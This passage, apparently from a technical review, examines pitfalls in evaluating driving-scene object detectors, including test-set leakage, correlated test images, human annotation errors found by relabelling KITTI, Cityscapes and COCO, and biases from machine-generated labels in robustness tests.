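Ramos and colleagues didn't examine any driving datasets, so it isn't clear how common this problem is for road images. The safest precaution is to record the test drives after the newest pretraining images. The pretraining data then can't contain the test frames, although it may still contain older photographs of the same streets.

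Repeated tuning can also leak information about the test set into a model. In the first round of the GTSRB competition, a public leaderboard showed each score immediately, so teams that entered many variants could keep the settings that scored best without training on any test images.

Suppose ten variants of a program all have a true accuracy of 98%, and chance typically moves each score by half a percentage point. The best of the ten will score about 98.8% on average, and the best of a hundred such variants would score about 99.3%. The excess is smaller with real variants because programs with similar settings make many of the same mistakes, but the best score will still tend to be too high.

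For later competitions, Stallkamp and colleagues recommend a limit of three to five entries and suggest hiding the exact ranking during the submission phase. A tester working alone can reduce the risk of overfitting to the test set by tuning only on the validation set and recording every run on the test set. These precautions are particularly important for robustness tests, because a small set of night or fog images is easy to fit by chance.

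### What engineers at a carmaker report

Babu and colleagues interviewed ten people at one carmaker about leakage. The six who build the models or prepare the data had all encountered it, at work or in their own projects, but the two system designers and two verification engineers had not.

Most of the cases came from how the data was split. One engineer pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Another found that both sides of a split contained drives through the same location, recorded in different directions. A verification engineer warned against repeatedly re-splitting the data, because old test images then move into training and no valid test set remains.

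One participant became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations with little training data. This is a good check for a robustness test, because a surprisingly high score on a rare condition may mean that the training set contains images closely related to the test images. Other participants compare CLIP embeddings or group images by GPS position, and one recommended a fixed evaluation set from completely different locations.

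The participants who had encountered leakage at work said they caught it in pilot projects, long before production. Babu and colleagues take this as a sign that the company's safeguards work. The interviews are weak evidence for that, because engineers can't report leaks they never noticed, and the participants came from only two teams.

### How many independent cases a test set contains

A clean split doesn't make the test images independent. GTSRB's final test set has 12,630 images but only 421 tracks, each with 30 images of the same sign. If a branch covers half of a sign, the classifier may get most of the images in that track wrong.

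The effective number of images is a way to express this. Let n be the number of images, m the number per track, and r the correlation between the results on two images of the same track. For independent images, the variance of a track's average score is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance for a single image. With correlation, it is:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The uncertainty is therefore the same as for a smaller number of independent images:

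n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

GTSRB's within-track correlation isn't known, so the table shows several possible values, with the 95% margin at an accuracy of 98%.

| Correlation within a track | Effective images | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | ±0.24 |
| 0.1 | about 3,240 | ±0.48 |
| 0.5 | about 815 | ±0.96 |
| 1 | 421 | ±1.34 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is four times as wide as for independent images. The committee of networks that won the 2011 final with 99.46% would have a margin of about 0.5 points, twice its lead over the best person. The tester can estimate the correlation for a new test set by comparing how often two images of the same track are both misclassified with how often two images of different tracks are.

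More frames of the same signs add very little to the effective number of independent cases. With 250 images per track instead of 30, GTSRB's test set would have 105,250 images, but the effective number would rise only from 815 to about 839. With just 5 images per track, it would still be about 702. An annotation budget is therefore much better spent on new signs than on extra frames.

### Classes that rest on two signs

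Having too few signs is a particular problem for rare classes. A GTSRB class with the minimum of nine tracks has only about two physical signs in the final test set, shown in 60 images.

If a classifier gets all 60 images right, its recall for the class is 100%. If the images were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 94% to 100%. But if the classifier either recognises a sign throughout its track or fails throughout, the two tracks give only two independent results, and the interval runs from 16% to 100%.

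If the classifier fails on one of the two signs, recall for that class falls by 50 points, which also lowers the mean recall over GTSRB's 43 classes by 1.2 points.

Before reporting a score for a class, the tester should count the physical signs in that class. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds more than 90% of signs of one type, it has to find 29 out of 29 different signs. With fewer signs, listing the result for each one or combining similar classes is more honest than giving a percentage.

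### Resampling whole drives

The formula for effective images works for a simple accuracy score with equal tracks. For mAP, or for drives of different lengths, it is easier to estimate the uncertainty by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. From a test set of, say, 50 drives, draw 50 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some drives will appear several times and others not at all.
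2. Compute the score on all the frames of the drawn drives.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The rest span the 95% interval.

Resampling whole drives preserves the correlation between frames from the same drive. Suppose a test set has five drives with 40 signs each, and a detector finds 40, 39, 38, 37 and 10 of them. The last drive was in heavy rain. Overall recall is 164/200, or 82%. If every sign were an independent case, the 95% interval would be about 77% to 87%. Resampling by drive gives about 53% to 98%, because the result depends mainly on how often the rainy drive is drawn. Five drives are too few for a reliable interval of any kind, but the wide range at least shows that the recall estimate is uncertain.

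When comparing two detectors, the tester should use the same drawn drives for both, as Poh and colleagues do. A difficult drive then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference. For the same reason, when measuring a robustness drop on a test set that shows the same streets by day and at night, the tester should draw the day and night drives along a street together.

Resampling the test drives doesn't account for differences between training runs. In Poh and colleagues' same-scene comparison, LTF lost 3.8 points from training on the geographic split, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 5.0. When they paired training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the loss ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points. A difference of about a point between two detectors could disappear after retraining, which is a good reason to train each one several times.

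Even whole drives may not be independent. LTF gained 2.8 points from the geographic split at places without an earlier training drive (95% interval 1.1 to 4.8). Leaving out the ten or so Singapore drives, which all came from one vehicle, reduced the gain to 0.2 points. It is safer to resample drives as one group if they share a vehicle, a day or a neighbourhood.

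## Errors in human annotations and what they do to scores

Even with a clean split and enough independent drives, errors in the ground truth make a score wrong. People usually draw the boxes, and they make mistakes. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) distinguishes three kinds: overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and wrong classes.

### How each kind of error changes the score

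Suppose a test set contains ten stop signs. A detector draws accurate boxes around nine of them, misses the tenth and reports nothing else. The table shows how a single annotation error changes the detector's score. AP has two columns because the effect depends on how confident the detector was about the affected sign.

| Annotation of the stop signs | Precision | Recall | AP if least confident | AP if most confident |
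|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No box on a sign the detector found | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Misplaced box on a sign it found | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wrong class on a sign it found | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| No box on the sign it missed | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If annotators leave a sign unboxed, a correct detection of it counts as a false positive, as with GLARE's unlabelled signs. This reduces the score most when the detector is confident, because a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers precision at every entry below it. A badly misplaced box reduces the score more than a missing one, because the detection counts as a false positive and the sign also counts as missed.

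A wrong class label affects the scores of two classes. If the annotator labels a stop sign as a yield sign, the stop-sign score changes as if the box were missing, and the yield class gains a sign that a correct detection won't match. If there are two real yield signs and the detector finds both, the mislabeled sign lowers yield recall from 2/2 to 2/3.

The last row matters most for hard conditions. When annotator and detector overlook the same sign, the detector gets a perfect score.

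*Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (Kim, Munsif and colleagues, 2025) also counts duplicate and group boxes as annotation errors. A detection can match only one of two duplicate boxes, so the other counts as a miss. If one box covers a row of five bicycles, a detector that boxes each bicycle separately typically gets five false positives and a miss.

### Relabelling four datasets

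Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how common these errors are by relabelling images from KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC. They commissioned 5,000 hours of annotation work, in these steps:

1. Three people in turn search each image for one class at a time and put a point on every object, including doubtful ones. Each person sees the earlier points and adds any that are missing.
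2. Two people in turn draw or correct a tight box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 people vote on the class, starting from a proposed class, which can sway some of them. Unclear objects get more votes.
4. Experts remove duplicate boxes.

For the Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the original boxes and only added objects. Experts then searched a sample of images from each dataset for objects that the old or new annotations had missed.

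| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Change | Objects missed originally | Objects still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |

The new annotations are more complete, but they also miss some real objects. In KITTI, 849 original boxes had no counterpart among the new ones, and a manual review found that 594 of them marked valid objects. Anyone who relabels a test set should check the old boxes before discarding them.

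### How much of KITTI's gap was deliberate

Most of the missing objects behind the 60% figure lie in "don't care" regions that KITTI's annotators set aside deliberately, so the figure makes them look more careless than they were. The table gives counts of missing boxes under increasingly narrow definitions.

| Missing boxes in KITTI | Number | Share of the original count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 | 57.4% |
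| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Outside these regions and at least 25 pixels high | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Stricter criterion, whole image | 961 | 2.4% |
| Stricter criterion, outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 1.0% |

Penquitt and colleagues' stricter criterion includes only objects at least 40 pixels high with a vote-based class probability of at least 0.8. The 4.7% figure is the most relevant to KITTI's own benchmark, which uses the same 25-pixel limit.

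Similarly, Cityscapes annotators sometimes gave a group of bicycles a single label, and the comparison excludes these group labels. Some of the 59% increase in bicycles in the validation images therefore comes from bicycles that a group label already covered.

Penquitt and colleagues' conclusion that missing boxes are the main source of error in all four datasets depends on the criterion used. Under the stricter one, KITTI has 2,174 misplaced boxes and 961 missing ones, and misplaced boxes also outnumber missing ones in COCO and Pascal VOC. Some of the misplaced boxes may really be missing ones, because an unlabelled object counts as misplaced if a neighbour's box overlaps it slightly. Still, a test of large, clear objects needs careful checks of box position as well as a search for missing objects. Wrong classes are much rarer, at 1.2% of KITTI's original count under the stricter criterion.

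### Old and new scores

The next table gives each detector's AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, on the original and new annotations. The new annotations here include only objects with a class probability of at least 0.8. The first three detectors were trained on the dataset's original annotations. The other three detect objects named in a text prompt and were not trained on those annotations.

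| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

Grounding DINO rises from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes, so Penquitt and colleagues' description of the rankings as largely stable across datasets is too strong for driving data. The description holds for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only detectors next to each other in the ranking swap places.

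The KITTI result doesn't isolate the effect of annotation errors. According to the appendix, the researchers divided the labelled images 80/20, with 5,984 for training and 1,497 for validation. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, describes a random split by image with the same numbers of images and pedestrian boxes. The fine-tuned detectors in the 2026 study therefore probably trained on close neighbours of their test images.

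A detector can also learn from this kind of leakage which objects the annotators left out. If a parked car has no box in one frame, it probably has none in the next. A detector that has memorised the first frame leaves the car out of the second and avoids a false positive under the original annotations. RT-DETR-L's 78.5 therefore probably overestimates its performance on new roads, and part of the fall in its score may come from losing this advantage.

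Missing small boxes don't explain the whole fall either. RT-DETR-L's AP on large objects dropped from 80.2 to 44.4 while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5, although annotators had rarely missed objects of that size. The two sets of annotations must differ in other ways, perhaps in how they box partly hidden vehicles or separate cars from vans. Rare classes could also matter. Boxes for seated people rose from 40 to 229 in the validation images, and this class counts as much as cars in the mean.

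Retraining supports this explanation. When RT-DETR-L was trained on the new KITTI annotations, its AP rose by 34.1 points on the new annotations and fell by 44.0 on the original ones. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned detectors had overfitted, but it's at least as likely that the detectors had learned one set of annotation rules and were then scored against another, as can happen when a detector trained on Cityscapes is tested on Waymo.

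Better annotations can raise scores. All six detectors scored 2 to 10 points higher on Cityscapes with the corrected annotations. New boxes turn some false positives into correct detections, but leaving out doubtful objects may also have made the test easier. Even with the probability threshold lowered to 0.5, the validation images have 13% fewer annotated cars than before.

### Why robustness tests are especially vulnerable

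About 80% of KITTI's missing boxes are less than 25 pixels high, or 72% if the "don't care" regions are excluded. Penquitt and colleagues also found that annotators often overlook hidden or crowded objects, though the evidence is mainly examples and the increases in classes such as bicycles. Robustness tests are meant to include these small, hidden and crowded objects.

Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a set of night images, and the annotators box only the 70 easiest to see. Detectors A and B each find 65 of these. B also finds 20 of the 30 unlabelled pedestrians, and neither detector reports a pedestrian where there is none.

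| Detector | True recall | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 65/70 = 93% | 65/65 = 100% |
| B | 85% | 65/70 = 93% | 65/85 = 76% |

Detector B is clearly better than detector A at night, but the test ranks it lower. If both detectors find 95% of pedestrians by day and the daytime annotations are complete, measured recall falls by 2 points at night for each detector, while true recall falls by 30 points for A and 10 for B.

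KITTI and Cityscapes show clear daylight, so their miss rates don't measure how many objects annotators overlook at night or in fog. Annotators probably miss a larger share of objects in those conditions, unless they can consult a clear image of the same place, as ACDC's annotators could.

The two driving datasets also have no sign boxes, so the study's only evidence about traffic signs comes from COCO, where the number of stop signs fell from 75 to 52. Penquitt and colleagues attribute changes in such classes to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria. If all 52 are among the original 75, a detector that finds exactly the original signs now has a precision of 69%.

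### Repairing the annotations

Several people should search each image independently of the detectors under test. At the average annotation speeds for KITTI, three searches of 2,000 images for seven classes would take about 40 hours. Having two people box each of 10,000 objects and collecting 11 votes on each object would take another 92 hours. This is feasible for many robustness sets, though unclear objects need extra time.

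Simple relabelling can make annotations worse. In a 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people only whether each box contained a pedestrian, which introduced several hundred errors, more than it corrected. Asking two separate questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, gave better results, particularly with extra votes for unclear cases. The comparison somewhat favours the two-question method, because that method also produced the reference annotations.

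The votes can also become a soft label, which gives a probability for each class. If 8 of 11 people choose "car" and 3 choose "van", the soft label is 73% car and 27% van. The tester can then count only objects with, say, at least 80% agreement. As with foreign signs outside a detector's class list, the tester should ignore objects below the limit rather than delete them.

Soft labels can also be used to test whether a detector is unsure about the same objects as people are. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues propose a score for this, Average Similarity, which compares the detector's class probabilities with the votes. The score had practically no correlation with AP (r = −0.02). Disagreement about where a box should end matters for small objects, but the soft labels don't record it.

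Ignore regions, such as KITTI's "don't care" areas, suit distant crowds in which nobody can separate individuals. But KITTI's regions contain thousands of objects that people could identify, and ignoring these objects removes hard cases from the test. For a robustness set, annotators should box every object that people can recognise and ignore only the rest.

### Using detectors to find likely errors

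A detector can reduce the work of finding annotation errors by showing people where to look. The simplest method takes the detections that match no ground-truth box, ranks them by confidence, and has a person check those above a threshold. ObjectLab also accounts for how reliable the whole image's annotations seem. MetaDetect uses a second model to predict whether a detection is correct, and loss inspection looks for boxes on which the detector's training error is unusually high.

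Researchers have mostly tested methods for finding label errors on errors they added themselves, because nobody knew where the real ones were. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) used simulated errors for its main comparison and a manual review of 200 proposals for each real dataset. Such a review can measure precision but not recall, because it doesn't reveal the errors the method missed.

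The 2026 relabelling made it possible to measure precision and recall on real errors. In the table, precision is the percentage of flags that are real errors, and recall is the percentage of errors that the method flags.

| Method | KITTI precision | KITTI recall | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unmatched detections | 1.8 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 99.6 |
| Confident unmatched detections | 56.6 | 62.3 | 28.1 | 43.8 |
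| ObjectLab | 41.0 | 33.5 | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| MetaDetect | 51.2 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 33.5 |
| Loss inspection | 21.3 | 24.8 | 18.9 | 41.5 |

Ranking by confidence works best here, but it still misses more than a third of the errors in KITTI and more than half in Cityscapes. The KITTI errors include objects in "don't care" regions, so that result partly measures how well the method finds objects that nobody had tried to label. Penquitt and colleagues also chose each threshold using the known errors, which a tester with a new dataset can't do.

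The choice of detector matters as much as the method. Loss inspection used Cascade R-CNN, and the other methods used Grounding DINO. When confidence ranking also used Cascade R-CNN, its precision on KITTI fell to 28.2% and its recall to 30.5%. For large, clear errors on KITTI, MetaDetect with Grounding DINO did better than confidence ranking, with 35.6% precision and 47.6% recall.

Detectors cannot find some annotation errors at any threshold, because they never draw a box there. In the 2025 pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues compared the detectors' proposals with 330 known missing or misplaced boxes. YOLOX could find at most 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN at most 260. When small objects were included, the detectors missed up to 66% of the errors.

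A second model can take over some of the checking. *AutoVDC* (2025) uses a model that handles both images and text to judge the flagged boxes, and found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI. Without extra training, the model was poor at recognising misplaced boxes. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) also searched automatically and found 459 errors in Cityscapes, whereas relabelling found 5,249 errors from missing boxes alone. The criteria differ, but a short list of flagged errors is weak evidence that a dataset is nearly clean.

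A tester can first use flags to correct the obvious mistakes, then have people fully relabel a random sample of images from each condition. If the sample shows that 3% of pedestrians still lack a box in day images and 15% in night images, the tester needs to relabel the rest of the night images before measuring how much detection scores drop from day to night.

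## How detector-generated annotations bias robustness results

Using a detector to draw the boxes on thousands of night or rain images is faster than labelling them by hand, but it can hide the tested detector's errors. If both detectors miss a faded sign, the sign has no box and the test doesn't count the miss. People also overlook small and hidden objects, but their misses are less likely to coincide with the tested detector's.

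### How a detector gets into the ground truth

In the simplest case, a model produces all the labels and nobody corrects them. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes this process for nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of driving for testing path planners. One network finds objects in the lidar measurements, a tracker links the detections over time, and another network refines the position, size and speed of each vehicle. The system runs after the drive, so the tracker can use both earlier and later frames.

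Karnchanachari and colleagues also left out footage of heavy rain and night because this system's labels would have been worse in those conditions. This is reasonable for testing planners, but nobody can use nuPlan to measure how much a detector's score drops in heavy rain or at night. Its object classes also include no road signs except those at construction zones.

*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) claims near-human labelling performance but reports no comparison with human labels. It describes the automatic tracks in an earlier dataset from Lyft as often noisy, and those in Argoverse, another early dataset, as of lower quality, partly because the detector used to label Argoverse was trained on only 113 hand-labelled scenes.

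nuPlan's traffic-light labels come from the movement of other road users, not from the lights themselves. If cars are crossing the junction, the system labels their light green, and if they are slowing down or waiting, it labels the light red. These labels help a simulator reproduce realistic traffic, but they would be a poor test of a camera. A car that waits at a green light because the road ahead is blocked could produce a "red" label, and a lane without traffic produces no label at all.

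People can also correct a model's proposals. For the REAP patch benchmark, Hingun and colleagues used a classifier with about 98% accuracy to propose each sign's type. At that rate, about 290 of the 14,651 proposals would be wrong before anyone checked them.

Software can also transfer labels between frames or views, as in KITScenes, where it projects each sign from a 3D map into the images. One clear view of a sign can then be enough to box it in many images where it is hard to see. But this doesn't help if the sign is unrecognisable in every view, and a wrong class is repeated in every image of the sign.

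Keeping only the boxes that a detector finds in several versions of an image can make the labels less complete. Kim and colleagues created MJ-COCO, a version of the COCO dataset with machine-corrected labels. They ran a detector on six versions of each image, some of them flipped or enlarged, and kept only the boxes that appeared in at least four. This removes many false detections, but it also removes hard objects. If the detector found an easy sign in 90% of versions and a hard one in 30%, and the results were independent, the easy sign would get a label 98% of the time and the hard sign only 7%. Detections in versions of the same image aren't independent, so the real effect is probably weaker.

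### Why missing labels raise measured recall

True recall is P(found), the probability that the tested detector finds a real object. A test can count only objects that have a label, so it measures:

measured recall = P(found and labelled) / P(labelled)

This is the tested detector's recall on the objects that the labelling detector also found. If q is the share of real objects with a label, the error is:

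measured recall − true recall = (1 − q) × (recall on labelled objects − recall on unlabelled objects)

The error is zero if every object has a label, or if the tested detector finds unlabelled objects as often as labelled ones. The second condition rarely holds, because objects that are hard for one detector to find tend to be hard for others.

Suppose a test route has 100 signs, of which 70 are easy to see and 30 are hard because they are small, faded or partly hidden. In clear weather, the labelling detector draws boxes around 68 easy signs and 10 hard ones. The tested detector finds 67 easy and 15 hard signs in clear weather, and 60 easy and 3 hard signs in rain. Its true recall therefore falls from 82% to 63%.

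If the tester uses the 78 labels from the clear images for both conditions, the measured drop is too small. This example assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent within each group. In clear weather, the tested detector finds 67/70 of the 68 labelled easy signs and half of the 10 hard ones, or about 70 of the 78 (90%). In rain, it finds 60/70 of the labelled easy signs and a tenth of the hard ones, or about 59 of the 78 (76%).

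The error grows if the labelling detector also has to label the rain images. Suppose it boxes only 60 easy signs and 2 hard ones there. The tested detector finds about 52 of these 62 signs, so measured recall in rain is 83%. If both detectors miss the same signs as far as these numbers allow, measured recall is 100%.

| Labels | Clear recall | Rain recall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 signs | 82% | 63% | 19 points |
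| Machine labels from the clear images, used for both | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Separate machine labels, independent misses | 90% | 83% | 7 points |
| Separate machine labels, shared misses | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

With separate labels and independent misses, measured recall is 8 points too high in clear weather and 20 points too high in rain, so the measured drop is 12 points too small. In the last row, the detector seems to do slightly better in rain, although it misses more than a third of the signs.

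### Correct detections that count as false positives

Like human annotation errors, missing labels lower measured precision. Suppose the tested detector in the example never reports a sign where there is none, so its true precision is always 100%. With independent misses, its measured precision is 85% in clear weather. In rain, it is 94% with the labels from the clear images and 82% with separate labels. It rises to 94% because the detector no longer finds most of the hard signs, many of which have no label, so the rise is not a real improvement.

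One repair is to have people check the unmatched detections and add a label wherever the detector was right. This corrects precision but makes the recall estimate less accurate. In rain, the tested detector finds about 11 unlabeled signs. Adding them brings the total to about 73 labeled signs, of which the detector found 63, so measured recall rises from 83% to 86%. The signs that neither detector found still have no labels. Pooling detections from several very different models would reduce this problem, but some signs may be too hard for any of them to detect.

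### How labels favour related detectors

Two detectors are likely to miss the same objects if they have the same architecture, started from the same pretrained network or were trained on the same images. This is even more likely if one was trained on the other's output. The table compares three detectors on the separately labelled rain images. None of them detects a sign where there is none.

| Tested detector | True recall | Measured recall | Measured precision |
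|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the labelling detector | 63% | 83% | 82% |
| Related, with shared misses | 63% | 100% | 98% |
| Unrelated but better | 80% | 93% | 72% |

The best detector finds 66 easy signs and 14 hard ones, 17 more in total than either of the others, but it still scores below the related detector on both measures. A company that labels its test data with an older version of its own detector could reject a better design for finding signs that the old one missed.

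Kim and colleagues' results show a milder bias between label sets. They trained each of five detectors once on the original COCO labels and once on MJ-COCO, then tested both versions against the original validation labels and against Sama-COCO, a hand-corrected version of COCO. The table gives AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Detector | Original test labels, trained on COCO | Original test labels, trained on MJ-COCO | Sama test labels, trained on COCO | Sama test labels, trained on MJ-COCO |
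|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.367 | 0.349 | 0.356 | 0.358 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.294 | 0.286 | 0.281 | 0.286 |
| YOLOX | 0.453 | 0.433 | 0.447 | 0.457 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Libra R-CNN | 0.360 | 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.363 |

Training on MJ-COCO lowers all five detectors' scores on the original test labels but raises them on Sama's hand-corrected labels. YOLOX's score, for example, falls by 2 points on the original labels and rises by 1 point on Sama's. Kim and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that training on MJ-COCO consistently gives better results.

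This is only indirect evidence about machine-labelled tests, because both sets of test labels come from people. A direct experiment would score the same detectors on the same images, once against machine labels and once against human labels. Without such results for driving images, it is hard to say how large the bias usually is.

Machine and human labels can also follow different rules about what counts as an object. MJ-COCO has 2,684 labeled stop signs, 35% more than the original COCO training labels. When Penquitt and colleagues had people relabel COCO's validation images, the number of labeled stop signs fell by 31%. The two sets contain different images, but the opposite changes suggest that the model and the people treated doubtful cases differently.

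### When the drop looks too large

Machine labels don't always make a detector look more robust than it is. When both conditions use the same labels and misses are independent within each group, the measured drop is an average of the drops on easy and hard signs, weighted by the number of labels in each group. In the worked example, recall falls by 10 points on easy signs and 40 points on hard ones. Hard signs make up 30% of the real signs but only 13% of the labels, so the measured drop is too small.

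The error reverses if the tested detector already misses so many hard signs in clear weather that its recall on them can barely fall further. If it finds 67 easy signs and 3 hard ones in clear weather, but 50 easy signs and no hard ones in rain, its true recall falls from 70% to 50%. Its measured recall falls from 84.7% to 62.3%, a drop of about 22 points instead of 20.

False labels can have the same effect. If the labelling detector mistakes 15 reflections on the wet road for signs, a tested detector that correctly ignores them is scored as missing 15 extra signs. This lowers its measured recall in rain from 83% to 67% with the separate rain labels. The measured drop is then 23 points, although the true drop is 19.

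Correcting only the hard images also exaggerates the drop. A tester might have people complete the rain labels, because those look unreliable, but leave the machine labels for clear weather as they are. The tester would then compare an inflated 90% with a correct 63%, a drop of 27 points. Labels should be checked the same way for both conditions.

### Testing only the signs found in the clean image

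Some tests select their objects using the output of the detector being tested. REAP's attack success rate, for example, counts only signs that the detector found without a patch. This separates the effect of the patch from misses that would have happened anyway. But it also means that each detector is scored on a different set of signs, and a weaker detector's set usually contains easier signs.

Suppose detector A finds only the 50 easiest of 100 signs, and a patch makes it lose 5 of them. Detector B finds 90 signs and loses 18. The attack success rate is 10% for A and 20% for B, so A looks more robust, although B still finds 72 signs with the patch and A finds only 45.

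The same thing happens on a small scale in REAP-S. With the large patches, Faster R-CNN and DINO miss almost the same share of all signs, 85.2% and 85.1%. Faster R-CNN still looks slightly more robust because its attack success rate is 82.0%, compared with 83.5% for DINO. The success rate leaves out the hard signs that a detector misses even without a patch, which are 20.2% of all signs for Faster R-CNN and 12.8% for DINO.

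Hingun and colleagues report the miss rate over all signs alongside the attack success rate, so readers can see the difference. The equivalent for tests in rain or fog is to score every detector on the same human-chosen signs and report recall on both clean and degraded images.

If a detector finds no new signs in the harder condition, testing only on the signs it found in clean images gives the same result as expressing the drop as a percentage of the clean score. In the worked example, the detector misses in rain 19 of the 82 signs it found in clear weather, a loss of 23%. This figure is correct, but a reader who mistakes it for the fall in recall over all signs would overestimate the drop.

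### How readily people accept a proposal

Having people check machine labels helps only if the people are willing to disagree with the labels. Penquitt and colleagues measured this for class names. In their relabelling project, annotators saw each box with a proposed class and could accept it or choose another. For 1,000 randomly chosen objects per dataset, or per group of classes in COCO, 11 people also chose a class without seeing a proposal. The table gives the average probability of the proposed class, based on the annotators' votes.

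| Objects | Without a proposal | With a proposal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 points |
| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | +3.2 points |
| COCO, outdoor objects | 82.9% | 88.1% | +5.2 points |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 points |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 points |

The effect is large for kitchen objects but not apparent in KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues attribute such differences to how easily people can tell the classes apart. The outdoor group includes stop signs and traffic lights, so its figure of 5.2 points is the most relevant to traffic signs. The effect could be larger in a set with many similar speed limit signs.

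The experiment tested class proposals from people who had marked the objects, not boxes from a detector, so it doesn't show how often annotators accept a badly placed box or fail to notice a missing one. Missing boxes may be the harder problem, because annotators can check a wrong label they see, but nothing on the screen marks an unlabelled sign.

The Cityscapes part of the project provides weak evidence that people may search less carefully when an image already has many boxes. Annotators saw the original boxes on the training images and only added objects, but they labelled the validation images from scratch. They found missing objects equal to 7.6% of the original boxes in the training set and 12.2% in the validation set. However, the two sets show different streets, and boxes drawn from scratch can create extra mismatches with the original ones.

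The share of original boxes that were misplaced differs even more, at 2.2% in the training images and 12.3% in the validation images. This is mainly because the annotators were instructed not to move existing boxes, and a correction step repairs only the kinds of error that annotators are told to look for.

### Training on machine labels and testing on human ones

In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) used machine labels for training but not for testing. Their research group had recorded four kinds of route with five cameras, in fog, rain, snow and difficult light. They kept 156,345 images from these recordings, at two frames a second. They labelled 750 of the images by hand, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route and condition, and used those 750 to compare three models. YOLOv8 is fast enough to run in a car, Co-DETR is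 larger and slower, and SAM3 is a very large model that finds objects named in text. The table gives mAP on the hand-labelled images, averaged over the four routes.

| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |

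SAM3 had the highest overall average, 56.1 compared with 53.2 for Co-DETR, so Gohari and colleagues used it to label the other images. About 80% of its lead comes from the images without light. Co-DETR was slightly better in sunlight, rain and snow, so the best labelling detector depends on the condition. SAM3's score also varies a lot between conditions, and if its boxes were the ground truth, they would probably be least reliable in the dark, where good labels matter most for a robustness test.

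After training on SAM3's labels, YOLOv8 scored 50.2 on the hand-labelled images, up from 34.2. This is good evidence that machine labels can be useful for training, because SAM3 didn't draw the test boxes. Testing the retrained detector against SAM3's labels would probably have inflated its score, because its output closely resembled SAM3's.

Scoring against SAM3's labels would also have penalised the retrained detector for correcting SAM3's mistakes. In one foggy image, the detector left out a vehicle that SAM3 had wrongly reported, which would have counted as a miss. In a rainy image, it gave a vehicle the right class where SAM3 had the wrong one, which would have counted as both a miss and a false positive.

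The 16-point gain probably overestimates the improvement on new roads. Gohari and colleagues kept the 750 test frames out of training but don't mention excluding other frames from the same drives, so the training set probably included the frames half a second before and after a test frame, with SAM3's labels. They also used the test frames to choose SAM3, but this should matter little because there were only three candidates.

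Results for single conditions are even less certain. Each combination of route and condition has 30 frames and an average of about 127 labelled objects, so the reported gain of 32.7 points on residential roads in direct sunlight could change considerably with different frames. Stop signs are the only road signs among the eight classes, so the study provides little evidence about sign recognition.

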